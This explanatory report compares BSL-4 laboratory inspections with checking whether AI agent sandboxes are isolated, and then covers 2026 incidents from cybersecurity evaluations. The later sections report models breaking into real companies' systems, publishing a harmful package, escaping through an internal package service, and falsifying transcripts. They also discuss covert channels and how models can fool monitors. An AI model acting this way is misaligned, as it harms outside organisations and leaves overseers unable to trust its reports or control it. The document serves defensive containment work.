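Anyone can download the blank checklists that inspectors use, but a completed one is "Sensitive Select Agent Information", according to the Federal Select Agent Program's form for BSL-4 laboratories. The program began publishing annual totals in 2016, after an internal CDC review recommended more transparency, among other changes. The annual report doesn't link findings to named laboratories, so a neighbour of a BSL-4 building can learn how many serious findings the whole country had but not whether any concerned that building.

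Freedom-of-information requests produce a little more. Emails that CDC released about the Army institute at Fort Detrick show the dates and agendas of several inspections, but black boxes cover building numbers, most names and some of the equipment. Many of the boxes are labeled with the federal law that protects information about select agents. Hiding where a laboratory keeps Ebola virus makes sense because a thief could use the information, but there is much less reason to hide whether its exhaust filters passed their last test.

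### Oversight in other countries

No official public register lists all the world's BSL-4 laboratories. The *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 in operation, 3 under construction and 15 planned, across 27 countries. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, are supposed to declare their maximum-containment laboratories each year. Many submit nothing, and nobody checks the declarations on site.

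Supervision depends on the country. Canada licenses and inspects laboratories under a law that covers human pathogens generally, whereas the American program covers only listed agents. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, inspects high-containment work with both human and animal pathogens. China requires its highest-level laboratories to obtain national accreditation. ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risk introduced in 2019, is voluntary.

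No international body routinely inspects BSL-4 laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001. The World Health Organization inspects the two laboratories that hold the remaining smallpox virus, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Russia. These visits show that governments can accept foreign inspectors in a BSL-4 laboratory, but they cover only one virus at two sites, and the arrangement grew out of the eradication of smallpox.

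### Fort Detrick: repeated visits before a suspension

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, works with Ebola virus and anthrax. In May 2018 a flood disabled the steam plant that sterilised its wastewater, and the institute switched to treating the water with chemicals.

CDC knew about the problem almost at once, and its inspectors arranged to visit on 21 May, within days of discussing it with the institute by telephone. The agenda for a second visit in September covered staff training, the engineering controls and the studies meant to show that the new arrangements worked. CDC returned in March 2019 alongside the Army's own inspectors, who had planned a two-week inspection. While preparing, both teams asked which experiments would be under way and whether all three BSL-4 suites would be active.

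The suspension came only in July 2019, about 14 months after the flood and following another inspection in June. According to a local newspaper cited by the news site Maryland Matters, the reasons were that the wastewater system had failed to meet federal standards, staff hadn't followed local procedures, and some hadn't had periodic retraining.

In a statement, the U.S. Army (2020) attributed many of the problems to the failed steam plant and said employees' health had never been at risk. CDC's findings, which the television station ABC7 obtained, are hard to reconcile with this account. In one serious finding, a worker without the required respirator had repeatedly leaned into a room where colleagues were working on an infected monkey. CDC recorded this as a respiratory exposure to a select agent. In another serious finding, staff had propped open a door while removing waste, which raised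 the risk that contaminated air would reach people without respirators.

Reviewers found some of these faults only by watching video of staff working in level 3 laboratories. The building faults that ABC7 lists, such as cracks around a conduit box and in a ceiling, received the lowest grade. A spore test or a chemical reading could have checked the new waste treatment, but neither would have revealed that a worker was leaning into a room without a respirator.

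An inspection ended the problem, which counts in the system's favour. CDC partly lifted the suspension in November 2019, requiring approval for each set of studies, and restored the full registration on 27 March 2020. But inspectors had visited at least three times in the year before the suspension, while the institute relied on a replacement system that later failed to meet the standard. The public record doesn't show whether those visits missed the faults, found them and accepted promises of repair, or took place before the worst faults arose.

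### Dugway: a negative test that proved too little

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, irradiated them with gamma rays and sent the supposedly dead material to other laboratories, which used it to develop detectors and tests. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports that 575 shipments containing live anthrax went to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

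Dugway did test its product. After irradiation, staff put a sample into conditions where any living spores should grow. But a sample can be free of live spores when the rest of the batch isn't. If the survivors are spread at random and every one that lands in the sample grows, then

chance of missing them all = (1 − fraction tested)^(number of survivors).

Suppose staff test 5% of a batch in which 10 spores have survived. The chance that the test misses all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Testing 10% of the batch lowers that chance to about 35%. The real chance may be higher, because spores damaged by radiation can take longer to grow and may not appear before the test ends.

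An inspector who read the file for such a batch would have seen a written procedure, a record that staff had followed it, and a negative result, all of which could be accurate. To find the fault, the inspector would have had to ask how few survivors the test could detect and whether the radiation dose suited the number of spores in the container. Comparing results across many batches could also have revealed the problem. If ten batches each held 10 survivors, about four would fail the 5% test, which would be a strong reason to doubt the six that passed.

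A Defense Department review committee reported in July 2015 that 17 of the 33 batches it had tested from Dugway's stock contained live spores. The committee attributed the failure largely to weak protocols. The department's laboratories used different doses and tests, and had too little science to base either on. A later Army investigation also blamed leadership failures.

The fault lasted for more than a decade, through repeated federal inspections. One of Dugway's customers, a private laboratory in Maryland, discovered it in May 2015 when it grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The laboratory had tested the material itself, while the inspectors had relied on Dugway's tests.

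The program didn't know how common such failures were. It told GAO of 10 cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 11 more. The current federal rules (eCFR) generally release a killed agent from control only if the laboratory has validated its method and confirmed the result with a viability test. A laboratory that validates its method on an easily killed strain must validate it again on any strain that is harder to kill. These rules address the weakness at Dugway, although a viability test on too small a sample can still miss survivors.

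### Pirbright: drains that everyone knew were old

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people, but Britain places the virus in its highest category for animal pathogens because it spreads easily among livestock. On 3 August 2007 officials confirmed an outbreak on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the Pirbright site. The Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, and Merial, a company that made vaccines in large volumes, both worked with the same strain at Pirbright.

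HSE's *Final report on potential breaches of biosecurity at the Pirbright site* (2007) reconstructed the virus's likely route out of the site. Wastewater was treated first inside Merial's plant, which probably left some virus alive, and then again elsewhere on the site. Any surviving virus travelled between the two treatments through underground drains. Investigators found cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes. Heavy rain in July probably helped contaminated water reach the soil, and construction vehicles then carried the soil onto a road near the first farm. HSE presented this as the most likely explanation because no test could recover the virus's actual path.

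The drains were part of the containment boundary because the waste inside them wasn't yet safe. A camera or a pressure test would have shown their condition, but the main problem was that nobody had provided the money to replace them. Brian Spratt, a microbiologist who led a separate government review in 2007, found that people at the site had worried about the old pipes for several years. The institute, Merial and the environment department, Defra, had discussed replacing them.

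Defra licensed and inspected work with the virus. It was also a major customer of the institute and took part in discussions about who should pay. An inspector in that position can record a fault, but stopping the work would disrupt research and vaccine production that the inspector's own department relies on. The fault continued until animals fell ill. The disease reached eight premises, and HSE later took over inspection of animal-pathogen laboratories.

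### The 2025 closure at Fort Detrick

Fort Detrick also houses the National Institutes of Health's Integrated Research Facility, a BSL-4 laboratory. In April 2025 the US health department halted research there and put the facility's director on leave. The department cited problems with contract staff that had compromised the facility's safety culture. News reports described an allegation that one researcher had damaged a colleague's protective equipment.

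Officials gave no reopening date when they stopped the work. The program's count of eight American organisations with BSL-4 approval is from the end of 2024, so fewer may have been doing such work since then.

If the allegation is true, a pressure test might have found the hole in the equipment, but only after somebody had made it. Yearly tests of fans, filters and alarms would not have shown that colleagues might harm one another. Managers and other staff were much better placed than a visiting inspector to notice that risk.

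### Which faults a gauge would have shown

Instruments could have found several of these faults. Smoke would have revealed the cracks at Fort Detrick, and a camera would have revealed the state of Pirbright's drains. Propping a door open usually changes the pressure difference between two rooms, so someone checking the building's records may find evidence of it.

Dugway needed a better protocol, because more frequent inspections against the old one would only have confirmed that staff had followed it. At Pirbright, the people responsible already knew about the fault, so the site needed a regulator willing to stop the work until someone paid for new pipes. The missing respirators and gloves at Fort Detrick and the alleged damage at the Integrated Research Facility were failures of conduct, and finding such failures depends on video, unannounced visits and colleagues who are willing to report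 what they see.

These cases probably make gauges look less useful than they are. Nobody holds an official inquiry when a pressure alarm sounds and an engineer replaces a fan belt. Inquiries examine faults that got past the routine checks, so they can't show how many faults those checks caught. They do show that an inspector should spend extra time on what the laboratory's own test could have missed and on repairs that have been outstanding for years.

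## Checking from inside whether an AI system is isolated

An engineer with full access to an AI system's environment can read every setting that defines its boundary, which is a more complete examination than a laboratory inspector can make of a wall. But no single reading shows whether the system is isolated, so the engineer has to combine several checks and repeat them whenever something changes.

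In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to tests in which their models had reached outside systems. Anthropic wrote practices for the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and says it also follows them internally. OpenAI published a plan for securing its research computers. Anthropic's practices are more useful on what to check before a run, while OpenAI's plan is more useful on indirect paths and on who responds to an alarm.

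### Saying what must stay out of reach

The tester starts with a list of things the system must not reach. It usually includes the internet, the developer's internal network, the machine that hosts the sandbox, stored passwords, and the answers to whatever test the agent is taking. The list depends on the task. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild an application after using it, an agent that found the original source code could copy it. The benchmark therefore gives the agent the running application, a workspace and some tools, but withholds the source code, the hidden tests and all credentials.

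A check of what an AI system can reach should also include other AI agents, which are easy to forget. A developer may run thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox, and check only that none can reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages through a shared package service. A test for internet access wouldn't have covered that link.

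Singh and colleagues propose that sandbox claims should state the system, the assumptions, the measurement, the conditions tested and the remaining uncertainty. For example, an isolation claim might read: "In version 41 of this environment, a process running under the agent's account could not connect to anything except the model interface. We read the firewall rules and tried 60 other addresses. We assume that the firewall software has no unknown flaw." This is much longer than "no internet access", but a reader can see what would make it false.

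A laboratory's designers settle most of the containment boundary when they draw the building. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, counts the anteroom of a level 3 laboratory as part of the containment area, so air that moves from the laboratory into the anteroom hasn't escaped. An AI operator has to draw the boundary again for each task, because different tasks need different tools. The operator also has to keep agents apart because they could share what they learn about their containment. This has no close equivalent in a laboratory, where microbiologists separate strains to avoid contamination.

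### Tracing each permitted service outward

Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. An agent that writes software usually needs packages (ready-made pieces of code), and an agent whose model runs elsewhere needs a connection to it. Anthropic's default permits only the model connection. The company also wants access keys kept outside the sandbox so that the agent can't take and reuse them.

The tester should find out what each permitted service can reach and whether one agent can leave something in the service for another to read. The table lists the answers for an imaginary coding sandbox.

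| Permitted connection | Where it may lead | How agents might share it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | The developer's model servers | Stored files or past conversations | Which functions the access key allows |
| Package server | Public package registries | Stored packages and uploaded files | The server's own outbound rules, and who can write to it |
| Name lookup, which turns names into network addresses | Outside lookup servers | Stored answers | Whether it forwards names it doesn't know |
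| Log collector | Any system that processes the logs | Log entries | Whether agents can read logs as well as write them |

The package server shows why the second column matters. Suppose the sandbox has no direct route to the internet, and its firewall allows only one connection, to a package server inside the company. The server stores popular packages and, when somebody requests any other package, fetches it from a public registry and passes it on. A tester inside the sandbox tries to connect to 50 outside addresses, fails every time, and reports that the sandbox has no internet access.

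All 50 results are correct, but the claim is still false. The agent can get material from the internet by requesting it from the server, and the registry receives a request that the agent chose. The test missed this, and would have missed it with 50,000 addresses, because it only tried direct connections from the sandbox to the internet. The agent's request travels over two connections, one from the sandbox to the server and another from the server to the registry.

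The tester can find the path by running the connection test on the package server itself, or by requesting, from inside the sandbox, a harmless package that the server doesn't yet hold. If the package arrives, the server must have fetched it. The operator can then fill the server with approved packages and cut its outside connection, or keep the connection and change the claim to "no direct internet access, but packages available from a public registry through an internal server".

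A claim weaker than full isolation is acceptable if it is accurate. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software for deployment, routes the agents' outbound traffic through a logged proxy that allows connections to package registries, and it checks the isolation with live probes. But the grading side had unrestricted outbound access when it built the software. A claim about the agent's own session can still be true, but a tester who wants to know what the agent's work can connect to also needs to examine the machines that later run it.

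OpenAI's plan prohibits high-risk work from accessing the internet either directly or through an intermediate service, which it calls "transitive" access. Yet it allows such work to use a cached internet service where a task needs one. This exception would undermine the rule if the service fetched new pages on request instead of supplying only stored ones. OpenAI says that other research work may use live fetching case by case, which suggests that it treats live fetching differently from cached access, but an outsider would want to see how the service is set up. The plan also calls for isolating, restricting or replacing shared services, and for stopping a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

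Laboratories have indirect paths too, such as the drains at Pirbright, but a drain's route is fixed and an engineer can trace it with a camera. A shared service's connections depend on its settings, which a colleague who doesn't know about the sandbox may change at any time.

### Why nobody can list every route

Computer scientists have known for half a century that such lists are hard to complete. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to anyone except the customer. Leaks are harder to detect than wrong answers because they usually leave the customer with no evidence.

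The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed transitivity, a rule that if a confined program calls another program, the operator must either trust the second program or confine it too. The package server in the example breaks this rule because it has its own route to the internet, and nobody has shown that it won't use that route on an agent's behalf.

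Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and another program can read. Legitimate channels are meant to carry some information but can carry more than intended, as when a program encodes a message in the size of its bill. Covert channels aren't meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can vary its load on the machine, and another program can measure the resulting changes in speed. Security engineers now often count storage channels as covert channels too. Lampson doubted anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He was writing about programs on a single computer, and a modern research cluster shares far more equipment among many more programs.

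Information has many more routes out of an AI system than a microbe has out of a laboratory, because it can travel through anything that one program can change and another can observe. A microbe has to travel in air, liquid, solid material or a living body, so an engineer can follow each of these to the boundary.

Covert channels matter more for some isolation claims than for others. A faint signal between neighbouring sandboxes could disprove a claim that two agents can't communicate. But an agent trying to break into a distant computer needs a route that carries its commands out and usually brings the replies back. Varying the load on a shared processor doesn't provide that route unless a program with outside access detects the signal. A tester with limited time should therefore trace the shared services first.

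Operators can also limit the capacity of a channel they can't close. Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer control everything that enters the channel, and to have the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. Because this can be inefficient, he suggested only limiting the channel's capacity for customers who could accept some leakage. A channel that carries one bit a second would leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes but would need about 250,000 years to leak a one-terabyte file. A leak at that rate could therefore be disastrous for a password store but trivial for a large model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

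A list of approved packages works in a similar way. If an agent can request only one of 1,024 approved names, each request carries at most 10 bits, apart from anything the agent conveys through its timing. Without such a limit, the agent can write a whole sentence in the name it requests.

### Reading the configuration

Engineers can read software settings in full, and the settings in force on a network determine what it lets through, unless the software that applies them has a fault. This gives engineers an advantage over someone testing a building, because a laboratory's drawings show where the walls should be but not a gap behind a pipe.

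*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, a tool that reads the settings of networks on Amazon's cloud service and works out which connections they allow. Tiros combines a general description of how the network's components behave, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules, with a snapshot of one customer's settings. An engineer then asks a question, such as which machines someone could log in to from the internet. Tiros turns all of this into a logic problem and searches for a path that every component would accept, without sending any traffic.

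Testing every possible connection instead would take far too long. The older, still common form of internet address allows about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,536 numbered ports. Trying them all from one sandbox at a million attempts a second would take almost nine years, and the settings would have changed long before the test finished. When Backes and colleagues ran Tiros on 10,000 snapshots of customers' networks, the faster of two methods never took more than 2.6 seconds. Artificial networks with very many distinct paths were harder. On one with 10,000 machines, that method took almost an hour and the other took 81 seconds.

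According to *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, Tiros finds any path that exists within the part of Amazon's network rules that it models. But a model of the network alone could miss an indirect path through a package server, because the server's own programming makes it fetch files on request. Tiros can follow one kind of indirect path, because its rules state that a machine can tunnel to another if it can log in directly or through a series of machines in between. An operator could write a similar rule for services that fetch things, but someone would first have to find out what each service fetches. The inventory of permitted services provides this information, so even a perfect reading of the firewall is incomplete without it.

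The engineer should read the settings actually in force, because the intended configuration file may be out of date or overridden. This check is worth a lot of effort. When Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various misconfigurations, but it found no case in which a model had broken through the company's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Unknown flaws also matter, since OpenAI's models exploited one in 2026, and reading the settings would not reveal a flaw in the software that enforces them.

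Another advantage of software is that engineers can copy it. They can attack a copy of the environment, switch off its protections one at a time, or compare it with last week's version to see which rule changed. Nobody can build a second BSL-4 laboratory to test what happens when the power and the spare fan fail together. A copied sandbox is a fair test only if the engineers copy the shared services too, because an indirect path may run through one of them.

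### Attempting connections from inside

Even after a careful reading, the settings need a practical test, because the system may not enforce them as written. The test should run from the agent's own account, with the agent's tools. An administrator's account may have different permissions, so testing from it could make the agent seem more or less isolated than it is.

*RecreationWorld* creates an unprivileged account for the agent and tests the boundary from that account before each run. If an isolation check fails, the run is invalid regardless of the model's score. The network controls vary by platform. The Ubuntu version filters traffic by the agent's account, while the macOS and Windows versions block traffic by default for the whole machine. The web version lets traffic out only through narrow relays to the model and to the website that the agent must copy. The Android version relies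 on using offline materials and removing credentials, and according to the paper, nobody has yet confirmed a traffic filter for it.

Testers need to decide in advance what result each attempt must produce. The checks in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) include attempts to read hidden answers, write files, start new processes and open outbound connections. The sandbox must deny these attempts, and a marker that the testers planted must remain unseen. Every check must pass before the experiment that depends on it begins. The marker is useful because an error message shows only that one request failed, whereas a marker that turns up where it shouldn't proves that information got through.

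If every connection in a test fails, the boundary may be closed or the testing tool may be broken. The tester should therefore include a permitted connection that ought to succeed. In a copy of the environment, the tester can also open the boundary on purpose and confirm that the tool detects the opening. Similarly, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* on level 3 laboratories requires them to confirm that their airflow detector agrees with the airflow they observe.

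When there are several barriers, each needs its own test. OpenAI plans two layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and another across the wider cluster of computers. If a tester tries both at once and the connection fails, one layer could still be missing. Technicians scan each HEPA filter in a series separately for the same reason. In software, the tester can disable one layer in a copy of the system and see whether the other still blocks the connection.

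A fixed list of escape attempts covers only the routes its author thought of, and a capable agent may think of others. Anthropic therefore wants testers to have the model itself look for weaknesses before the evaluation starts. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and it has no internet access. Ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape doesn't cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. Anthropic recommends testing at length beforehand because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

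Having a model try to escape resembles the spore tests that laboratories run on their sterilisers, but a failed escape is weaker evidence than a vial of dead spores. The model may have had too little time or poor instructions, and a model with aims of its own might choose not to reveal what it had found. Testing with a more capable model than the one to be contained would give some of the safety margin that laboratories get from using resistant spores, but a developer testing its newest model may not have a better one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) rightly concludes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

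Testers should also check that the agent's task is possible. Anthropic warns that when a challenge's target is offline or the challenge has no solution, agents often look for other ways to complete it, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area. AISI is adding its own checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Laboratories have no reason to do anything similar, because a virus doesn't respond to how its experiment is going.

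### Comparing the results with outside records

The tester's results come from inside the sandbox, so the tester should compare them with records that the agent can't change. A firewall or proxy outside the sandbox can log each connection, its destination and the amount of data transferred. Each attempt the tester made should appear there as blocked. If one is missing, the log may not cover that route, and the tester can't treat a lack of other entries as evidence that no other connections were made. Any unexpected successful connection needs an explanation before the run goes ahead.

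An agent's transcript can't replace a network log, because the agent may have falsified it. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. A network log kept elsewhere is harder to tamper with, provided that neither the agent nor any service it controls can write to it. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it and its testing partner could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly, and listed this among the measures that might have prevented its own incidents.

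Permitted connections also need monitoring, because a rule that blocks all other connections doesn't affect them. OpenAI plans to monitor its approved connections for data leaving, unusual volumes and signs of intrusion. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them.

Laboratories have a close counterpart in the building control system. The Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL3 ABSL3 Verification Process and Requirements* (2023) encourages laboratories to keep the system's pressure data from failures and drills. Pressure data are more informative than traffic data in one important way, because they show the state of the boundary at every moment, whether or not any microbe was near a gap. A traffic log records only attempted traffic, so an open route that nobody has used leaves no trace. Although an empty log is good evidence that nothing has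 left, it is therefore weak evidence that the system is isolated.

### Repeating the checks, and how many to make

The Federal Select Agent Program counts even a fan repair as a major change that calls for a new ventilation test. Comparable changes happen far more often in software, through updates, new tools, changed firewall rules and new access keys. A change to a shared package server alters the boundary of every sandbox that uses it, even if nobody has touched the sandboxes.

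Anthropic asks for verification before every evaluation, and OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. Automation makes frequent checks practical, because a script can read the settings and try a list of connections without shutting anything down. An operator can also record a fingerprint of the settings, which is a short code computed from the settings files that changes if they change. The operator can then refuse to start a run if the fingerprint differs from the one at the last test. Long runs also need checks partway through, because settings can change during the run.

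When there are thousands of environments, a tester may be tempted to check only some of them. If the tester chooses at random from a very large number, the chance of missing every open one is

(1 − share open)^(number checked).

Suppose that 1% are open. A check of 100 misses them all with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. A check of 300 misses them all about 5% of the time. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

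| Share of environments open | Chance that 100 checks miss them all | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |

So 300 clean results are fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% of the environments are open, but they don't show that all of them are closed. If 0.5% of 10,000 environments were open, that would be 50, and a capable agent needs only one to get out. The faults that matter may also be far rarer than 1%. Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A random check of 300 of those runs would have missed all six about 99% of the time.

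The calculation also assumes that the test detects every open environment it examines. If it detects only half of them, and 1% of all environments are open, a check of 300 will find none about 22% of the time. If the test can't detect indirect paths at all, as in the package-server example, checking more environments won't reveal them.

Engineers can often do better than choosing environments to check at random, because they usually build environments from templates, and a faulty template makes every copy faulty. If 10,000 environments are built from 100 templates, with 100 copies of each, and one template leaves the network open, a random check of 100 environments has about a 37% chance of missing the fault. Checking one environment from each template also takes 100 checks, but it is certain to find the fault as long as nobody has altered the copies.

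The better solution is to have software read the settings of every environment and to use sampling only for slow tests, such as a supervised escape attempt. Software can check every environment because reading a configuration file leaves it intact. Laboratory staff can rarely test everything they make. At Dugway, they had to rely on a sample because testing all the material for live anthrax would have used it up.

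### Naming who may stop the run

Before a run starts, the operator should decide who can stop it if a check fails and what happens if that person doesn't answer. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

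An agent that makes one attempt a second can make 1,800 before a thirty-minute deadline, so people need an automatic control that acts before they can. In its own high-risk tests, Anthropic now uses a classifier, a program that labels actions as acceptable or suspicious. When it detects an aggressive attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must run a monitor that has the permitted scope, watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond that scope. AISI is introducing similar monitoring. It also now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access in cybersecurity tests, where agents used to have access by default.

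Monitoring during training carries a risk that laboratory alarms don't. If a model loses reward whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving, it may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop misbehaving. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid creating that incentive.

Stopping an AI test run is much easier than stopping a laboratory, though it can't recall a message or file that has already left. A BSL-4 laboratory that suspends its research still has to keep its fans running, treat its waste and look after infected animals, and its regulator has to weigh those difficulties before ordering a halt. An AI operator who stops a test run mostly loses computing time, so the operator has little excuse for letting the run continue while people work out whether an alarm is real.

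## Isolation claims that proved false in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests took place at Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for AI developers, where a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. Others took place on OpenAI's own research computers, where network controls blocked direct connections but agents got out through a service they were allowed to use. The UK's AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour in August, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose.

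### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up company's network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks in order to measure what the models could do, so the safety of other people's computers depended largely on whether the claim of no internet access was true.

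Anthropic has identified four incidents across seven runs. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. In a third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The earliest incident was in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

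The January incident means the claim had been false, at least some of the time, for about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic started looking on 23 July only because OpenAI had disclosed its own failure two days earlier. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, had found three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching the network traffic would have had plenty of time to step in.

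The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed that a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic later reported that this search, which relied on AI agents, had missed some transcripts from environments that were also connected. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and the January incident was among them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

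The second search is better evidence than the first, mainly because it relied much less on beliefs about which environments were connected, and those beliefs had already been wrong. But transcripts, like traffic logs, don't reveal an open route that no agent tried, so even 481 million of them can't show how many environments had a working connection.

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because the prompt told them they were offline, so they treated those systems as part of the exercise. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the prompt might therefore not have prevented that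 attack, but closing the connection would have.

A false isolation claim can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model argued so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. A network log avoids this error because it records where the traffic went, whatever the model believed. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

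Other developers had relied on the same boundary. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI models had broken into a real website from an environment that the prompt described as offline. Meta also reported a breach by one of its models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who said that ensuring models can't reach the internet is a matter of "basic control measures".

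### Irregular's account and its critics

In August, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed the problem to internet access that the company had "unintentionally made available". The post focuses on the exercise in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Irregular's engineers normally check that such names are unused, but they missed this website because it was little known. The instructions gave the models the target's simulated addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed within the simulation.

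Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That figure is reassuring about how often models attacked outsiders, but it is little evidence of whether the simulations were isolated. If all 10,000 runs of an exercise had a working internet connection and a model used it to attack someone in only one of them, the claim "no internet access" would still have been false in all 10,000. The attacks were hard to find in transcripts because they were rare, but a tester could have discovered the open connection in any affected run by trying to load a public website.

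The company also says its monitoring failed because logs from a hacking test are full of attacks and existing tools flag most of the legitimate ones, so a reviewer has to find one forbidden attack among thousands of permitted ones. This does make it hard to judge whether a particular attack was within the rules. It is a weaker excuse where the environment was supposed to be offline, because any successful connection to an outside address would then have been suspicious, even if the agent was only reading a web page.

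Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized Irregular's post in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post doesn't give dates or the number of incidents, say who is responsible for the repairs, or offer criteria an outsider could use to verify them. Woodward also objected that Irregular treats several break-ins as one incident because they share a cause.

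The criticism is largely fair. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. A customer with transcripts can investigate the discrepancy, while a member of the public can only choose whom to believe. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* likewise found few details of how Irregular had fixed the fault. (The headline's "escape" is misleading, because the models used a connection that was already open.)

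One of the remedies is Irregular's plan to recheck its fictional names before each run. This could catch a real website that was missed when the exercise was designed, because looking up the exact name should find any working website, however obscure. Woodward is less convincing here, as he argues that the recheck would help only if the website had appeared after the exercise was designed.

Irregular maintains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers have it. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Calcalist, in *We still have a lot to improve*, that more research was needed on tools to prevent damage. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had meanwhile cut off internet access for all the models it tests. This step is sensible and would be easy to test if Irregular let someone do so.

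### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had built a more elaborate boundary, with each agent in its own container and network controls that blocked direct connections to the internet. Agents got software from a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI reports that agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to get past the boundary. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass their test.

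On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls were still blocking direct connections to the internet. When they blocked an agent's attempt to connect, the agent connected through the package service instead.

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to get out through the package service and failed | No reported response |
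| 26 May | Some reached the internet through it | An internal team saw disallowed internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Some took administrator control of the service | An alert led to an investigation, but the run continued |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use made the service unavailable | After a second alert, OpenAI shut it down |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Some reached the internet again | No reported response |
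| 11–13 July | Some broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Some gained wider control of OpenAI's research systems | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |

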